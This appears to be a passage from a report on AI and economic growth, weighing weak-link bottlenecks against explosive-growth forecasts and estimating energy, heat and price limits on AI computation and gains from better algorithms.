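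Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly point to "weak links", tasks that remain slow after machines have taken over the rest. In a study of American growth, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, but people still limit how fast the remaining tasks get done. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

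A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose AI provides unlimited work on some tasks, and people move to the share f of tasks that it can't do. If tasks substitute for each other about as poorly as workers and machines do in the American economy, output rises by a factor of 1/f². Automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold, and automating half raises it fourfold. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and automating 2 percent of tasks raises output by 4 percent. So both sides can accept that bottlenecks matter and still disagree enormously, because they expect AI to automate different shares of tasks by a given date.

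The same formula weakens one of the arguments against an explosion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI's work will remain a bottleneck even if AI does 99 percent of everything else. If one percent of tasks stay human, the formula allows a 10,000-fold increase. Growth would eventually stop, but only after a change far greater than the Industrial Revolution. The 10,000-fold figure assumes unlimited AI work, which is impossible, so the true gain would be smaller and would depend on the supply of computation.

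Forecasts of economic growth vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even. The XPT superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that output would grow more than 15 percent in at least one year by 2100. They also gave a 3.75 percent chance that this would happen by 2070, which is inconsistent because the chance can't be lower over the longer period. At the low end, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. In the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who expects at least 30 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and research, describes a model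 by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

This dispute affects the GWP bound less than improvements in FLOP per dollar could. Suppose GWP grows 3 percent a year until 2040 and 30 percent a year for the next decade. In 2050, GWP and the bound would both be about ten times as large as if growth had stayed at 3 percent. A 49 percent yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar over that decade would raise the bound 54-fold. Faster economic growth would probably also bring more research on chips, so GWP and FLOP per dollar could rise together.

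### Limits set by energy and heat

Computation takes energy and gives off heat, so it has physical limits that don't depend on prices or GWP. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, multiplies the available power by the number of operations per joule. The world uses primary energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting all fuel as well as electricity from wind, water and the sun. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, which Sharma considers realistic for AI work in 2026, all of that energy would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, five times today's working bound.

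Computers run on electricity, though, and power plants lose much of the energy in their fuel. Shiller puts world electricity production at about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.4 × 10^12 watts. At Sharma's efficiency, that would support 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the working bound. So even if manufacturers could supply all the chips today's GWP could buy, running them would take more electricity than the world produces.

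This ceiling rises as chips become more efficient. Shiller estimates that efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year, which would raise the ceiling tenfold in about seven years. Sharma also calculates a ceiling for a civilisation that uses as much power as a planet receives in sunlight, about 10^16 watts. At today's efficiency, that civilisation could perform 10^28 FLOP/s.

GATE has a much higher limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the highest efficiency that conventional chip technology could theoretically reach, about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, or 4,000 times Sharma's figure for today. The second is the most heat that GATE assumes computers could sustainably give off, about 5 × 10^22 joules a year, or 1 percent of the solar energy that the Earth receives. Usable computation levels off gradually in the model, so chips nominally capable of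 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year deliver only half of that.

The limit is two million times the working GWP bound. Reaching it would take 5 × 10^22 joules of electricity a year, which would cost about $1,400 trillion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 11 times this year's GWP. The 1 percent is a choice about how much heat to accept, so only the efficiency figure is a limit on the technology.

That efficiency figure also limits how cheap computation can become. At that price, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Even if chips were free and as efficient as that figure allows, a dollar would buy at most 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The high end of the measured trend would exceed this limit before 2050, so it can't continue that long without much cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip. At 49 percent growth a year, FLOP per dollar would reach a tenth of the limit in 2050 and the limit itself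 about six years later. Cotra's model caps FLOP per dollar at 10^24, and reaching that cap would require electricity at about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### More from each FLOP

Better algorithms let AI do more with the same number of FLOP, so a limit on FLOP does not set a fixed limit on what AI can do. GATE accounts for this with effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It cites estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for five years, 10^32 FLOP would achieve what takes between 1.3 × 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP today, with no change in the GWP bound.

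Better software also spreads faster than better hardware, because a better algorithm can run on every chip already installed, while a new chip design helps only chips not yet made. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore focuses on software. AI systems that improve AI software could start on the next improvement almost immediately, but better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

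The price of a given result has fallen much faster than the price of a FLOP. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If a FLOP became 1.5 times cheaper each year, other changes must have cut the price a further 3- to 7-fold a year. Better algorithms probably account for a large part of that, but these are the prices AI companies charge, so smaller profit margins could explain some of it. The paper also found that much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models.

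Lower precision makes it hard to distinguish having more FLOP from using them better. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic nominally doubles the GWP bound, but each operation carries less information. The world gains only if the software can tolerate the less precise numbers. Cotra's price forecast includes further cuts in precision, so part of the thousandfold gain by 2050 would come from less precise operations.
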